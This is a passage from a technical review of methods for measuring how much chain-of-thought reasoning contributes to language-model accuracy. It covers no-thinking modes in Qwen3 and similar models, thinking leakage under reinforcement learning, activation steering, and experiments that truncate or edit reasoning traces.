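One question asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of $5\sqrt{5}$. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B worked out the width and then the area in all three versions of the question. With an added instruction to answer without reasoning, it gave only "yes" or the letter of the right option in the first two versions, but still wrote out the whole calculation in the open version.

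How often a model writes out its reasoning with thinking switched off also depends on the subject. On four-option questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen3-32B gave just the answer in 95.5% of its humanities replies but 36.4% of its science and mathematics replies. An experimenter who compared the effect of switching thinking off across these subjects would be comparing mostly direct answers in the humanities with mostly worked answers in science and mathematics.

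A stronger way to prevent reasoning is to begin the answer for the model. Lei and colleagues started the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, which the model had to fill in. The table gives mean accuracy for the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all with thinking switched off.

| Added to the prompt or reply | Yes or no (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Open (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
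| Nothing | 83.9 | 77.7 | 83.8 |
| Instruction to answer without reasoning | 83.9 | 72.7 | 71.6 |
| Reply begun with an open answer box | 74.7 | 59.9 | 32.8 |

A paper could report any of the three rows as accuracy without thinking, yet on open questions they range from 83.8% to 32.8%. The low figure doesn't measure the models' true ability without reasoning, because the 51-point drop combines lost reasoning with effects of the answer format and scoring. Models rarely give an answer before their working unprompted, so the open box is an unusual start. Some replies left the box empty or unclosed, or put the reasoning inside it. The researchers also scored only the first box, so a model that later corrected a wrong answer got no credit.

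### What a no-thinking score needs beside it

"No thinking" can therefore mean a bare answer, a worked solution after an empty block, or thinking that the model resumed under another name. Most benchmark scores average over a mixture of these. If a share $p$ of replies are direct, the overall drop is

$$D = p\,d_{\text{direct}} + (1-p)\,d_{\text{other}}$$

where $d_{\text{direct}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ are the average drops, compared with normal thinking, on the questions that received each kind of reply. Suppose direct answers cost 20 points and the other replies cost nothing. With QwQ-32B's proportions, the overall drop would be 14.4 points on GSM8K and only 4.7 on MATH500, the harder benchmark. A reader who saw just those two numbers might conclude that thinking matters less for harder problems, when in fact the model had simply done more of it there.

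Dividing the overall drop by $p$ doesn't reliably estimate the drop we'd see if the model had to answer every question directly, because the model tends to answer directly on easier questions.

Readers can interpret a drop in performance when thinking is switched off only if the study reports the exact text the model continued from, the average length of its replies with thinking on and off, and the share of replies that contain reasoning. Length alone doesn't show which replies contain reasoning, so someone has to read a sample of them or have a tested judge do it. Lei and colleagues point out that a short reply can contain the one equation that solves the problem, while a longer one may be filler.

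## Does the gap close when answering without thinking becomes familiar?

An experimenter can estimate how much an unfamiliar format lowers a model's scores by switching thinking off on questions that shouldn't need reasoning.

| Questions | Thinking (%) | No thinking (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of single facts | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Multi-step problems | 80 | 35 | 45 |

If recalling a fact takes no reasoning, the format must account for the 5 points lost on the recall questions. Subtracting those from the 45 points lost on the multi-step problems leaves 40 due to lost reasoning. This estimate is better than the 45 points alone, but it also assumes that the format does equal harm on both sets.

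### Is the format cost equal on both sets?

"Equal" could mean, for example, that the format subtracts the same number of points from both scores, or that it reduces the odds of a right answer by the same factor. On the recall questions, the odds fall from 19:1 to 9:1. The same proportional fall on the multi-step problems would take the odds from 4:1 to about 1.9:1, an accuracy of 65.5%.

The format might also disrupt every step of a problem. It lowers the success rate on recall to 90/95 of its former level. If a problem takes $n$ steps and each one independently suffers the same loss, the format alone would lower accuracy to

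$$80\% \times \left(\tfrac{90}{95}\right)^n$$

| Assumed effect of the format | Multi-step score from the format alone (%) | Points left for lost reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 5 points | 75.0 | 40.0 |
| Reduces the odds by the same factor | 65.5 | 30.5 |
| Disrupts each of 8 steps | 51.9 | 16.9 |
| Disrupts each of 15 steps | 35.6 | 0.6 |

The same scores are therefore compatible with a reasoning loss of 40 points or almost none, although the last row is an extreme case.

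*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows that an answer format that works for one kind of question may not work for another. Its fine-tuned models had seemed 3.0 points worse at common sense, but they were 1.7 points better when the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and asked only for a letter. The researchers withdrew the original claim. On logic questions, the letter-only format lowered the base model's accuracy to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. We can't attribute that drop to the format alone, since a one-letter reply also leaves no room for written steps.

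The assumption about recall is also doubtful. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked three hybrid models factual questions, most of which needed only one fact. Thinking raised the chance of at least one right answer in every model and on both datasets. It didn't help more on the questions labelled as complex, though there were few of these. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) looked at facts that models had already stored. Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

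Some of the 5-point drop on recall may therefore come from losing the help that thinking provides. If so, the format accounts for less than 5 points, and subtracting all 5 makes the reasoning loss look too small. A format that disrupts every step has the opposite effect and makes the loss look too large. Because either error is possible, the 40 points are neither an upper nor a lower limit.

Gekhman and colleagues avoid part of the problem by staying in thinking mode. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the uninformative sentence "Let me think.", either written once or repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. The model recalled more facts when the sentence was repeated. Both versions use thinking mode, so a general preference for that mode can't explain the difference.

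### Training the model to answer without thinking

A more direct control is to train the model in no-thinking mode and measure the gap again. Accuracy should recover while the replies stay short if the unfamiliar format caused the drop. If the model needed the reasoning, accuracy should stay low, or recover only when the model writes its reasoning somewhere else. But the trained model, like the retrained image classifiers, is no longer the one that showed the original drop.

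Getting a model used to short answers doesn't necessarily restore its accuracy. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared a model trained repeatedly on written solutions with one trained on them once. After further training on answers alone, the repeatedly trained model had lost more accuracy, and its median reply was 103 tokens long, against 1,294 for the other model. Adding "Wait" whenever a reply ended early recovered only 6.5% of this extra loss, while twenty training updates on written solutions recovered 97%.

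This result also shows that training can mislead when used as a control. The drilled model could still reason, but its score after answer-only training would not have revealed that. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on answers with an empty think block and on answers with no block had different effects on whether models kept reasoning afterwards, and that a model's default format didn't reliably protect its reasoning. If training damages the thinking mode, the gap between modes can shrink even if the no-thinking mode doesn't improve, so it is safer to compare the trained model with the original model's thinking mode.

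### What reinforcement learning brings back

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models in no-thinking mode with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote five replies and a program checked the final answers. Training then made the correct replies more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward didn't depend on a reply's length or style, although replies had a maximum length.

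On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy without thinking from 17% to 43%. The original model scored 74% with thinking, so training closed a little under half of the gap. All three models' replies also became longer and more reflective.

| Model | Tokens per reply, before and after | Reflection words per reply, before and after | Shift towards thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
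| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 0.21 |

The last column shows how far training moved the models' no-thinking activations along a "thinking direction", where 1 is the full difference between the modes. To find this direction, Zhu and colleagues had the original model read the same replies after a thinking prompt and after a no-thinking prompt, and took the average difference in its activations. They used the same text throughout, so the shift isn't simply a result of longer replies. But Qwen3-8B's activations moved just as far in unrelated directions, so training had other effects too.

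The trained models were still far from full thinking mode, in which the originals wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and 120 to 130 reflection words per reply. To test the effect of further change in the same direction, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the weight changes from training by a constant. With the changes doubled, Qwen3-8B scored 69% and wrote 14,200 tokens per reply. With them tripled, it scored 72%, close to the original model's 74% with thinking.

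Enlarging the changes also led the model to write a closing think marker in no-thinking mode, even though the prompt had already closed the empty think block. The original model never did this in 1,260 no-thinking replies, but with the changes tripled, the model did it in 51% of replies. Across all the enlarged versions, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the reply, almost exactly where it comes in thinking mode. The models were reproducing the structure of a thinking reply without having opened a think block. However, these versions are well outside the range that training produced, and accuracy fell again when the researchers enlarged the changes further.

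Rewarding correct answers may be enough to make a hybrid model resume thinking, which would explain the shift. Among replies to the same question, correct ones resembled thinking slightly more than wrong ones, as measured by the original model's probabilities. One training step with the real rewards moved the activations slightly towards thinking, while a step with the rewards shuffled within each group moved them slightly away.

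### Exchanging activations between the two models

Longer replies and higher accuracy could still be separate effects of training. To test whether they are connected, Zhu and colleagues exchanged part of the activations between the original and trained versions of Qwen3-8B while one of them generated an answer. For each layer, they chose eight directions using the original model: the average difference between its modes, and the seven directions that captured most of the remaining variation in that difference. If the columns of $Q$ are these eight directions, the exchange is

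$$h_{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_{\text{target}} + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

Here $h_{\text{target}}$ is the activation in the model that writes the reply, and $h_{\text{source}}$ is the activation in the other model as it reads the same tokens. The formula replaces the part of the activation that lies in the eight directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

For comparison, the researchers used the eight directions in which ordinary no-thinking activations vary most, and eight random directions. In this experiment, the original model scored 18.9% and the trained model scored 41.1%, a gain of 22.2 points.

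| Directions exchanged | Trained model with original values: accuracy (%) | Share of gain removed (%) | Original model with trained values: accuracy (%) | Share of gain transferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 24.4 | 75 | 30.0 | 50 |
| Highest variance | 36.1 | 22 | 24.4 | 25 |
| Random | 41.7 | −3 | 21.1 | 10 |

Reply length changed along with accuracy. When the trained model received the original model's values in the thinking directions, its average reply fell from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. When the original model received the trained model's values, its average reply grew from 2,700 to 4,500 tokens.

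The transfer to the original model is especially useful evidence because an intervention that only disrupted the network would be unlikely to improve its answers. The replacement activations are also fairly natural because they come from a closely related model reading the same text, but they may still conflict with the rest of the network.

Each condition used only two replies to each of the 90 problems, so a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The control directions also weren't matched for how much the two models differed along them, and exchanging directions that training had changed little would naturally have less effect. A stronger control would use directions that training changed just as much but that have no connection to thinking.

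### The heads that read the empty think block

Qwen3's no-thinking mode changes the prompt only by adding an empty think block of four tokens. These tokens can affect the reply only through attention. Zhu and colleagues found that about 90% of attention heads placed less than 1% of their attention on the block, while five to seven heads in each model placed at least 10% on it.

They then stopped chosen heads in the original model from attending to the block while the model read fixed replies. The table shows how far Qwen3-8B's activations and next-token probabilities moved towards those in thinking mode.

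| Heads prevented from reading the block | Shift towards thinking | Difference in predictions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.11 | 89 |
| The 5% that attend to it most | 0.78 | 72 |
| A random 5% | 0.03 | 3 |

The first row is unsurprising, since the block is the model's only signal for which mode to use. The second row shows that a small set of heads carries most of that signal. The same heads carry much of the change made by training. Copying the output of one head in layer 18 from the trained model to the original reproduced 44% of the activation shift. This head was among the 0.2% that attended most to the block.

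In this hybrid model, then, the empty block works as a learned signal to skip thinking, not as an unfamiliar input that confuses the model. Training seems to weaken the signal's effect. The experiments on heads used text that the researchers supplied, so they don't show how much each head contributes to accuracy.

### Steering towards thinking and back

In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) ran a second set of interventions on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, another hybrid model. They tested each model on 120 competition problems, with 16 replies per problem. Their leakage direction, $v$, is the average activation at layer 20 when the original model writes in thinking mode, minus the average when it writes in no-thinking mode.

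Liu and Honavar steered the original models in no-thinking mode by adding a multiple of $v$ at every token they generated, without changing the weights. The table compares steering at the most effective strength with the best GRPO-trained version.

| Model | Original, no thinking | Trained, no thinking | Original, steered | Original, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8%, 4,268 tokens | 47.2%, 9,293 tokens | 45.1%, 14,587 tokens | 55.7%, 17,782 tokens |
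| Qwen3-4B | 16.0%, 4,069 tokens | 44.5%, 8,912 tokens | 42.2%, 14,352 tokens | 54.4%, 17,552 tokens |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 18.0%, 10,268 tokens | 43.6%, 8,812 tokens | 46.1%, 25,995 tokens | 58.4%, 31,430 tokens |

Steering closed about 70% of the gap between the modes in all three models, with no additional practice at answering without thinking. But it also moved the activations towards those of thinking mode, which the models may have practised more on problems like these. Steering with a tight cap on reply length would help show whether the gain came from the more familiar activations or from the longer reasoning.

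Steered models produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many reasoning words as trained models for each point of accuracy gained. Zhu and colleagues also found that a steered model that wrote as many reflection words as a trained one was less accurate (29% compared with 43%). Training may therefore have made the models reason better as well as more.

MiniCPM is an apparent exception to the general pattern, since its replies became shorter after training. Before training, 31.7% of its no-thinking replies got stuck in repetition, compared with 1.6% afterward. Removing these loops would shorten the average reply and could also raise accuracy. Some of MiniCPM's initial deficit may therefore have come from a poorly working no-thinking mode rather than from the lack of reasoning.

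Liu and Honavar also reversed the intervention. They measured how far training had moved each model along $v$ and subtracted that amount while the trained model wrote its replies, which they call counter-steering. The share of the training gain that disappears is the leakage ratio,

$$\lambda = \frac{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{counter}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $A$ is accuracy without thinking. For the best GRPO version of Qwen3-8B, counter-steering lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 34.9%. The original scored 17.8%, so the ratio is 12.3/29.4, or 42%.

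The researchers tested 15 versions trained with GRPO, fine-tuning on written reasoning, or a method in which the model learns from its original version. Nine had moved clearly towards thinking and gained at least 12 points. In these nine, the ratio ranged from 42% to 79%, and counter-steering removed an average of 54.5% of the gain. The range therefore describes only training runs that had shown both effects, not no-thinking training in general.

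A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a lot of leakage. The 79% came from a version of Qwen3-8B that lost 12.1 points under counter-steering, slightly less than the 12.3 the GRPO version lost. The first version's ratio was higher because it had gained only 15.3 points.

The rest of the gain may not be an improvement in direct answering either. After counter-steering, the GRPO version still wrote 6,991 tokens per reply, compared with 4,268 for the original, and used reasoning words about twice as often. Liu and Honavar acknowledge that a single direction may miss some of the leakage.

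### Could counter-steering simply damage the model?

Liu and Honavar ran several checks for general damage, and some are stronger than others.

They first subtracted each trained model's movement along two other directions, a random one and a reference axis. The reference axis pointed from the average no-thinking activation towards the average while the model wrote out its clean solution after thinking. Accuracy barely changed in either case, but the size of each intervention depended on how far training had moved the model in that direction. In Qwen3-8B, the movement along a random direction was about 60 times smaller than along $v$, so that control was too weak to rule out general damage. The reference axis was a better test in MiniCPM, where the movement along it was about half as large as along $v$. Subtracting that movement left accuracy at 45.1%, compared with 43.6% before, while subtracting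 the movement along $v$ lowered accuracy to 30.4%.

Two versions of MiniCPM had moved away from thinking during training and become less accurate. Reversing that movement meant adding $v$, which raised accuracy from 16.2% to 17.9% in one and from 6.8% to 8.5% in the other. Doubling the intervention raised both scores further. If the intervention caused general damage, it should have made these versions worse too. However, this only tests the harm from adding $v$, and subtracting it might still be disruptive. Subtracting $v$ from the original Qwen3-8B, which had no training gain to lose, lowered accuracy from 17.8% to 11.1%. The drop could come from damage, or from losing reasoning that the original model already did in its no-thinking replies.

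Repetition is the clearest sign that counter-steering does some damage. Across the nine versions that had moved towards thinking, counter-steering raised the average share of replies that got stuck repeating themselves from about 3% to 15%. Most of the affected questions had also caused repetition in the original models, so counter-steering may partly have restored that tendency. Among replies that ended normally, accuracy still fell from 45.9% to 34.2%, a drop 91% as large as the one across all replies. Repetition therefore explains little of the loss, although counter-steering can also damage replies without making them repetitive.

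Liu and Honavar also tried holding the activation along $v$ at its original average for every token, which resembles mean ablation in one direction. Across all 15 versions, this caused more repetition than counter-steering, probably because it also erased the normal variation from token to token, but it reduced accuracy less. They acknowledge that part of the loss under counter-steering comes from disruption and that a more natural intervention would measure leakage better. The ratios are therefore rough estimates, but together the checks make it unlikely that general damage explains most of the effect.

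### What follows for other models

These results are good evidence that unfamiliar format isn't the whole cause of hybrid models' drop in accuracy. Their developers had already trained them to answer without thinking, yet accuracy in that mode remained low. When researchers trained the mode further, accuracy recovered largely as the models went back to writing out their reasoning. Reversing part of the resulting change in activations reduced both accuracy and written reasoning.

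A model may also be able to improve without writing more. GRPO rewards any route to a right answer, and longer reasoning may be the easiest one for a hybrid model to learn. Wang and colleagues gave the thinking and no-thinking modes separate MLP blocks and got higher no-thinking accuracy with shorter replies. Some of the deficit in ordinary hybrids may therefore come from a poorly trained mode or from interference between the modes.

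The evidence is weaker for models that developers trained only to think, because an empty think block is unfamiliar to them. Training such a model to skip the block can also lead it to reason in the reply instead. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a model that was first trained only to think and then given larger rewards for right answers without thinking. On AIME 2024, its supposedly non-thinking replies averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking replies. Training had made the empty block familiar, but the model received the higher reward for replies that still contained reasoning.

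A length limit can reduce this problem, but a single limit for all questions works poorly, because thinking about an easy question can take fewer tokens than writing out the solution to a hard one. Gan and colleagues instead set a limit for each question, allowing non-thinking replies up to twice the average length of the solutions that the model wrote after thinking. Longer replies received the lowest reward, even if the answer was right. Fewer than 10% of the resulting non-thinking replies contained disguised thinking, but the limit still left room for a worked solution.

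None of these experiments tests single-token answers, which leave the model no room to write any steps. The matching control would train the model on bare answers and test it on new questions in the same format. In the invented example, suppose this training raised recall from 90% to 94% and multi-step accuracy from 35% to 43%. The simplest reading would be that the format had lowered recall by 4 points and multi-step accuracy by 8, leaving a loss of 37 points.

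The 8 points could still be too high if training taught the model to do more of the calculation inside its layers than the original could, or too low if training stopped before the model was fully used to the format. Giving a second copy the same amount of training with thinking on would show how much of the improvement came from practice with the questions. Testing both copies at several points during training would show whether accuracy without thinking had levelled off or was still rising.

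## What can be learned from cutting short or rewriting a reasoning trace?

An experimenter can let the model reason and then change the reasoning trace, the text in its think block, instead of switching thinking off. Cutting the trace short shows what the model can answer from its reasoning so far. Rewriting a step and letting the model continue shows whether that step affects the outcome. Both changes can also put the model in an unfamiliar state.

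### How to force an answer

Lanham and colleagues used an early form of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting chains of thought off at different points and checking whether the model's answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after a tenth of its reasoning as after all of it, the rest probably didn't determine the answer. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because either the missing steps or the interruption could have caused it.

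Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, forced answers from three Qwen3 models and from gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight reasoning models from OpenAI. They used the 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test with ten options. They let a model write its whole trace, kept only the first part (the first 512 tokens, for example), closed the think block, and took the answer letter with the highest logit as the forced answer. In the main Qwen3 experiments, they closed the block with a sentence from the Qwen developers' documented procedure, which says that the user's time is limited and the model has to answer now.

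In their paired experiments, Carlon and colleagues rebuilt each shortened trace from the stored tokens rather than from the text. A tokenizer can split the same text in more than one way, so converting the text back into tokens could give the model a sequence it never wrote, especially near the cut.

They also checked whether the procedure itself changes answers. When they replayed complete traces and read off the letter, it matched the model's own final answer in 98.3–100% of cases. It also made little difference whether they compared logits after the cut or let Qwen3-14B write a short answer. At 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 58.7% with one method and 58.5% with the other. Closing the block and asking for a letter therefore seems harmless after complete reasoning. This doesn't show that it is harmless in the middle of a calculation, because a complete trace has usually already reached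 its answer.

### Finished and unfinished runs

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without reasoning and 60.0%, 70.8% and 76.6% with reasoning limited to 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. Without a limit, it scored 76.8%. Many runs finished before reaching the limit and kept their own final answers, so the rising scores don't necessarily mean that the model's answer steadily improves as it thinks. Carlon and colleagues therefore report unfinished runs separately.

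| Token limit | Unfinished runs (of 500) | Accuracy, all runs (%) | Forced answers, unfinished runs (%) | Final answers, same runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 76.8 |
| 512 | 403 | 60.0 | 52.4 | 73.2 |
| 2,048 | 155 | 70.8 | 50.3 | 69.7 |
| 8,192 | 29 | 76.6 | 51.7 | 55.2 |

The last column follows from their other figures. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 354 answers were right, and 78 of these were forced, so the other 276 came from finished runs. Without a limit, the model got 384 right, so the 155 unfinished runs must have produced 108 right answers when allowed to continue, 30 more than when the experimenters stopped them.

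Forced answers from unfinished runs were right about half the time at every limit, so nearly all of the rise in overall accuracy comes from more runs finishing. The reasoning in unfinished runs may still have helped, because longer runs tend to come from harder questions, on which the model would probably have scored below 50.4% without reasoning.

The last two columns cover the same questions, so comparing them avoids this problem. Stopping the unfinished runs lowered the score by 20.8 points at 512 tokens and 19.4 at 2,048. Like the 10.4-point drop in *CALM*, these losses combine the effect of losing the remaining reasoning with any harm from the interruption itself.

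The starting score of 50.4% may be fairly trustworthy for Qwen3, because Qwen3 has a no-thinking mode that uses an empty think block. These models sometimes leave the block empty even with thinking on. Qwen3-8B did so in 980 of 4,011 responses on a mathematics benchmark, and Qwen3-14B in 223 of 4,039.

### Cutting by share instead of length

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested the same five models but cut each trace after 10%, 20% and so on of its length. Every question is then included at every cut, so the set doesn't shrink to the hardest questions. But the same percentage leaves different amounts of reasoning in different traces, since a tenth of a long trace can be longer than the whole of a short one.

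Accuracy rose most steeply over the last 40% of the trace. On GPQA Diamond, the models scored 30.8–42.3% with no reasoning and 49.0–73.1% with the full trace. But they got 7–11% of the questions right with no reasoning and wrong with the full trace. The models also became more confident as they reasoned, whether or not they were right, so a confident forced answer isn't good evidence that the reasoning has succeeded.

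The model Qwen3-8B became clearly less accurate when Ballon and colleagues gave it the last tenth of its trace. In 27% of its traces, it had written the command that puts a box around a final answer, and this biased the forced answer towards the letter "A". From the scores alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model's final reasoning had hurt its accuracy, but the problem was how the end of the trace interacted with the request for a letter.

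Both studies also measured how much probability the model gave to tokens that weren't answer letters. A high figure suggests that the model doesn't treat that point in the text as the place for an answer. For Qwen3-14B's unfinished runs on MMLU-Pro, Carlon and colleagues found that the valid letters received about 96% of the probability at 512 tokens and 94% at 2,048. This suggests that the answer format wasn't a problem, but the model's choice among the letters could still be unreliable.

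### Replacing the trace with text of the same length

A partial trace could help a model even if its content were irrelevant. It adds tokens, which give the model more positions to compute with, and it makes the text before the answer look more like what the model saw in training. To test this, both studies replaced the partial trace with three kinds of text of the same length:

- Random tokens from the vocabulary keep only the length.
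- The model's own tokens in a random order keep the words but not the argument.
- A trace from a different question keeps the style and structure of reasoning but concerns something else.

Carlon and colleagues ran this test on two models. The scores below combine both benchmarks and several token limits.

| Text in the think block | Qwen3-14B (%) | gpt-oss-20b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own partial trace | 52 | 39 |
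| The same tokens, shuffled | 43 | 33 |
| Random tokens | 39 | 31 |
| Another question's trace | 34 | 21 |

Swapping in another question's trace lowered scores by about 18 points in both models. The swapped trace has the right length and looks like ordinary reasoning, so the original trace's benefit must come from its information about the question. Some of this benefit remains when the words are shuffled, perhaps because they still include relevant terms or even the letter of the answer.

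Ballon and colleagues compared the same kinds of replacement text against giving the model no reasoning, which shows whether a replacement does harm or just fails to help. The table gives the range across their five models and two benchmarks for replacements as long as the full trace.

| Text in the think block | Change from no reasoning (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
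| The same tokens, shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Another question's trace | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Accuracy changed by at most about 4 points when the think block contained thousands of random tokens, which are about as unfamiliar as its text can be. Strange text alone therefore did little damage in these tests, possibly because the question was still in the prompt and the model only had to produce a letter. A long calculation that has to continue from the damaged text would be a harder test.

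### Why a fluent trace can do more harm than noise

The models could largely ignore random tokens and answer from the question alone. A trace from another question is harder to ignore because it looks like the reasoning the model normally relies on. It may bias the model towards a particular option, or lead it to treat the question as if it were about something else.

Suppose a model answers 45% of four-option questions correctly without reasoning. If it follows an unrelated trace 40% of the time, and the option it then picks is right only by chance, its accuracy is

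$$0.6 \times 45\% + 0.4 \times 25\% = 37\%$$

Changing the trace removed nothing that the model needed, but accuracy fell by 8 points. With ten answer options, the same behaviour would lower accuracy to 31%.

Neither random tokens nor another question's trace carries information about the current question, so by Li and Janson's argument the difference between their effects is spoofing. The swapped trace lowered the score by about 5 points more than random tokens did in Qwen3-14B, and by about 10 points more in gpt-oss-20b. Of the 18 points each model lost with the swapped trace, at most 13 in Qwen3-14B and 8 in gpt-oss-20b can come from losing the original trace's content.

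The swapped trace is therefore a good test of whether reasoning-like text helps by its form alone, but a poor measure of how much the original trace contributed. Random tokens measure that contribution better, though they may hurt performance themselves. The shuffled trace can't measure it because it still contains information about the question.

### Comparing two runs at the same stopping point

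Forced answers can also show whether one way of reasoning makes more progress than another in the same number of tokens. Carlon and colleagues tested this on the gpt-oss models, which have low, medium and high reasoning settings. They let the model finish at low or medium effort, then cut a high-effort run on the same question to the same length. They obtained both answers under the same medium-effort prompt, so that only the reasoning differed.

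Finished low-effort reasoning led to answers 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort reasoning cut to the same length. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro, the scores were 75.5% and 49.2%. This doesn't mean that the low-effort reasoning was better step for step, because the high-effort reasoning was cut off in the middle of a longer plan. High effort can be more accurate when the model is allowed to finish.

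To separate these effects, Carlon and colleagues stopped both runs at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which runs had finished. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b scored 19.0 points higher at low effort. Pairs in which only the low-effort run had finished contributed 15.8 of those points, and pairs in which neither had finished contributed 3.2. Across all eight such comparisons, the unfinished pairs contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and none of their accuracy differences was statistically clear.

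Comparing two unfinished runs is especially useful because the experimenter interrupts both. If the interruption harms both runs similarly, the harm largely cancels out. However, the comparison covers only questions on which both runs are still going, and these are probably harder than average.

The result also depends on the choice of score. The interrupted high-effort runs were much less accurate than the low- and medium-effort runs, but they had better log loss in all eight comparisons. This is because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, and incorrect low- and medium-effort answers often left almost no probability for the correct letter.

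### Does a request for brevity change the reasoning?

Carlon and colleagues used the same method to test instructions that restrict how Qwen3-14B reasons. One instruction was to be very concise and reach a usable answer quickly. On MMLU-Pro, it shortened the median trace from 1,083 to 679 tokens and raised accuracy at the 512-token limit from 59.7% to 63.5%.

The instruction was still in the prompt when the model answered, so it could have affected the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. The researchers therefore replayed both traces under the ordinary prompt, which reduced the gain from 3.8 to 3.1 points. The table breaks down this smaller gain by which runs had finished.

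| State at 512 tokens | Share of pairs (%) | Effect of the instruction (points) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither run finished | 61.9 | +2.7 | +1.7 |
| Only the concise run finished | 17.8 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Only the ordinary run finished | 1.7 | −6.0 | −0.1 |
| Both runs finished | 18.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

About half of the gain came from pairs where neither run had finished, so the instruction seems to improve the early reasoning as well as end it sooner. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

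Telling the model how many tokens it could generate before being stopped did not help. Its forced answers were about equally accurate whether or not the announced limit matched the real one. Carlon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read from the model's internal state which of four limits the prompt had announced. On GPQA Diamond, the classifiers were right 94% of the time just before the reasoning began, but only 26% of the time after 64 tokens of reasoning, which is about chance. This is consistent with the forced answers, since the model represents the limit at first but doesn't seem to keep track of it. A simple classifier could still miss information stored in a more complicated form.

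### Can a model recover from a bad start?

After cutting a trace short, an experimenter can let the model continue reasoning instead of forcing it to answer. Carlon and colleagues took traces in which Qwen3-14B had reached a wrong answer, kept the beginning of each, and had the model either answer immediately or continue reasoning.

Given the first 512 tokens of 123 such traces on GPQA Diamond, the model answered correctly 30.1% of the time when it had to answer immediately. When it continued reasoning, it answered correctly 38.2% of the time, which the researchers call rescue, and repeated its original wrong answer 37.4% of the time, which they call anchoring. Across both benchmarks and all cut points, continued reasoning rescued 26.5–38.2% of the answers.

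Some of this rescue is due to chance rather than self-correction. The model generates its text partly at random, so a fresh attempt would also solve some of the questions it had failed before. Rerunning the same questions from the beginning would show how much the bad start lowered the model's accuracy.

Ballon and colleagues gave the beginnings of one model's incorrect traces to another model, usually a stronger one. The stronger models often recovered if they could keep reasoning, but often repeated the weaker model's mistake if they had to answer immediately. A forced answer can therefore make a model look more dependent on a flawed trace than it would be in normal use, where it can correct the flaw by reasoning further.

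### Inserting text and letting the model continue

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this recovery on a much larger scale. They collected traces from nine models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved, as well as on science and logic problems. They cut each trace at five points, between 10% and 90% of its length, and edited it in one of seven ways:

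| Kind of edit | Change to the trace |
|---|---|
| Harmless | One step written by another model |
| Harmless | The whole trace so far in different words |
| Irrelevant | Random characters mixed into the last step |
| Irrelevant | A paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Misleading | A wrong next step |
| Misleading | An invented mathematical fact |
| Misleading | The opening of a trace on an unrelated topic |

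The model that wrote the trace then continued from the edited version eight times. The researchers counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

The models recovered in most cases, often almost perfectly. Larger models did better, and early edits did more harm than late ones. But irrelevant and misleading text could make the reasoning more than 200% longer. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that these edits hardly mattered, even though the model had done a lot of extra reasoning to undo them. This resembles self-repair, except that the repair is visible in the text and the extra reasoning is easy to measure.

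The extra length also complicates studies that limit the number of tokens. If a model needs 3,000 tokens to recover from an edit and the limit is 2,000, accuracy will fall even though the edit didn't permanently remove anything the model needed.

Rewording the trace had the opposite effect, shortening the reasoning and lowering accuracy. The rewording was meant to preserve the content, and 100 reworded traces were compared manually to check this. Since little or no information was lost, the unfamiliar wording seems to be responsible. However, the rewording also removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which von Recum and colleagues found help models correct themselves. These expressions may therefore be part of how the model reasons and not just its style. The comparison with the other edits is also uneven, because rewording changes the whole trace so far, while the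 others affect only the last step.

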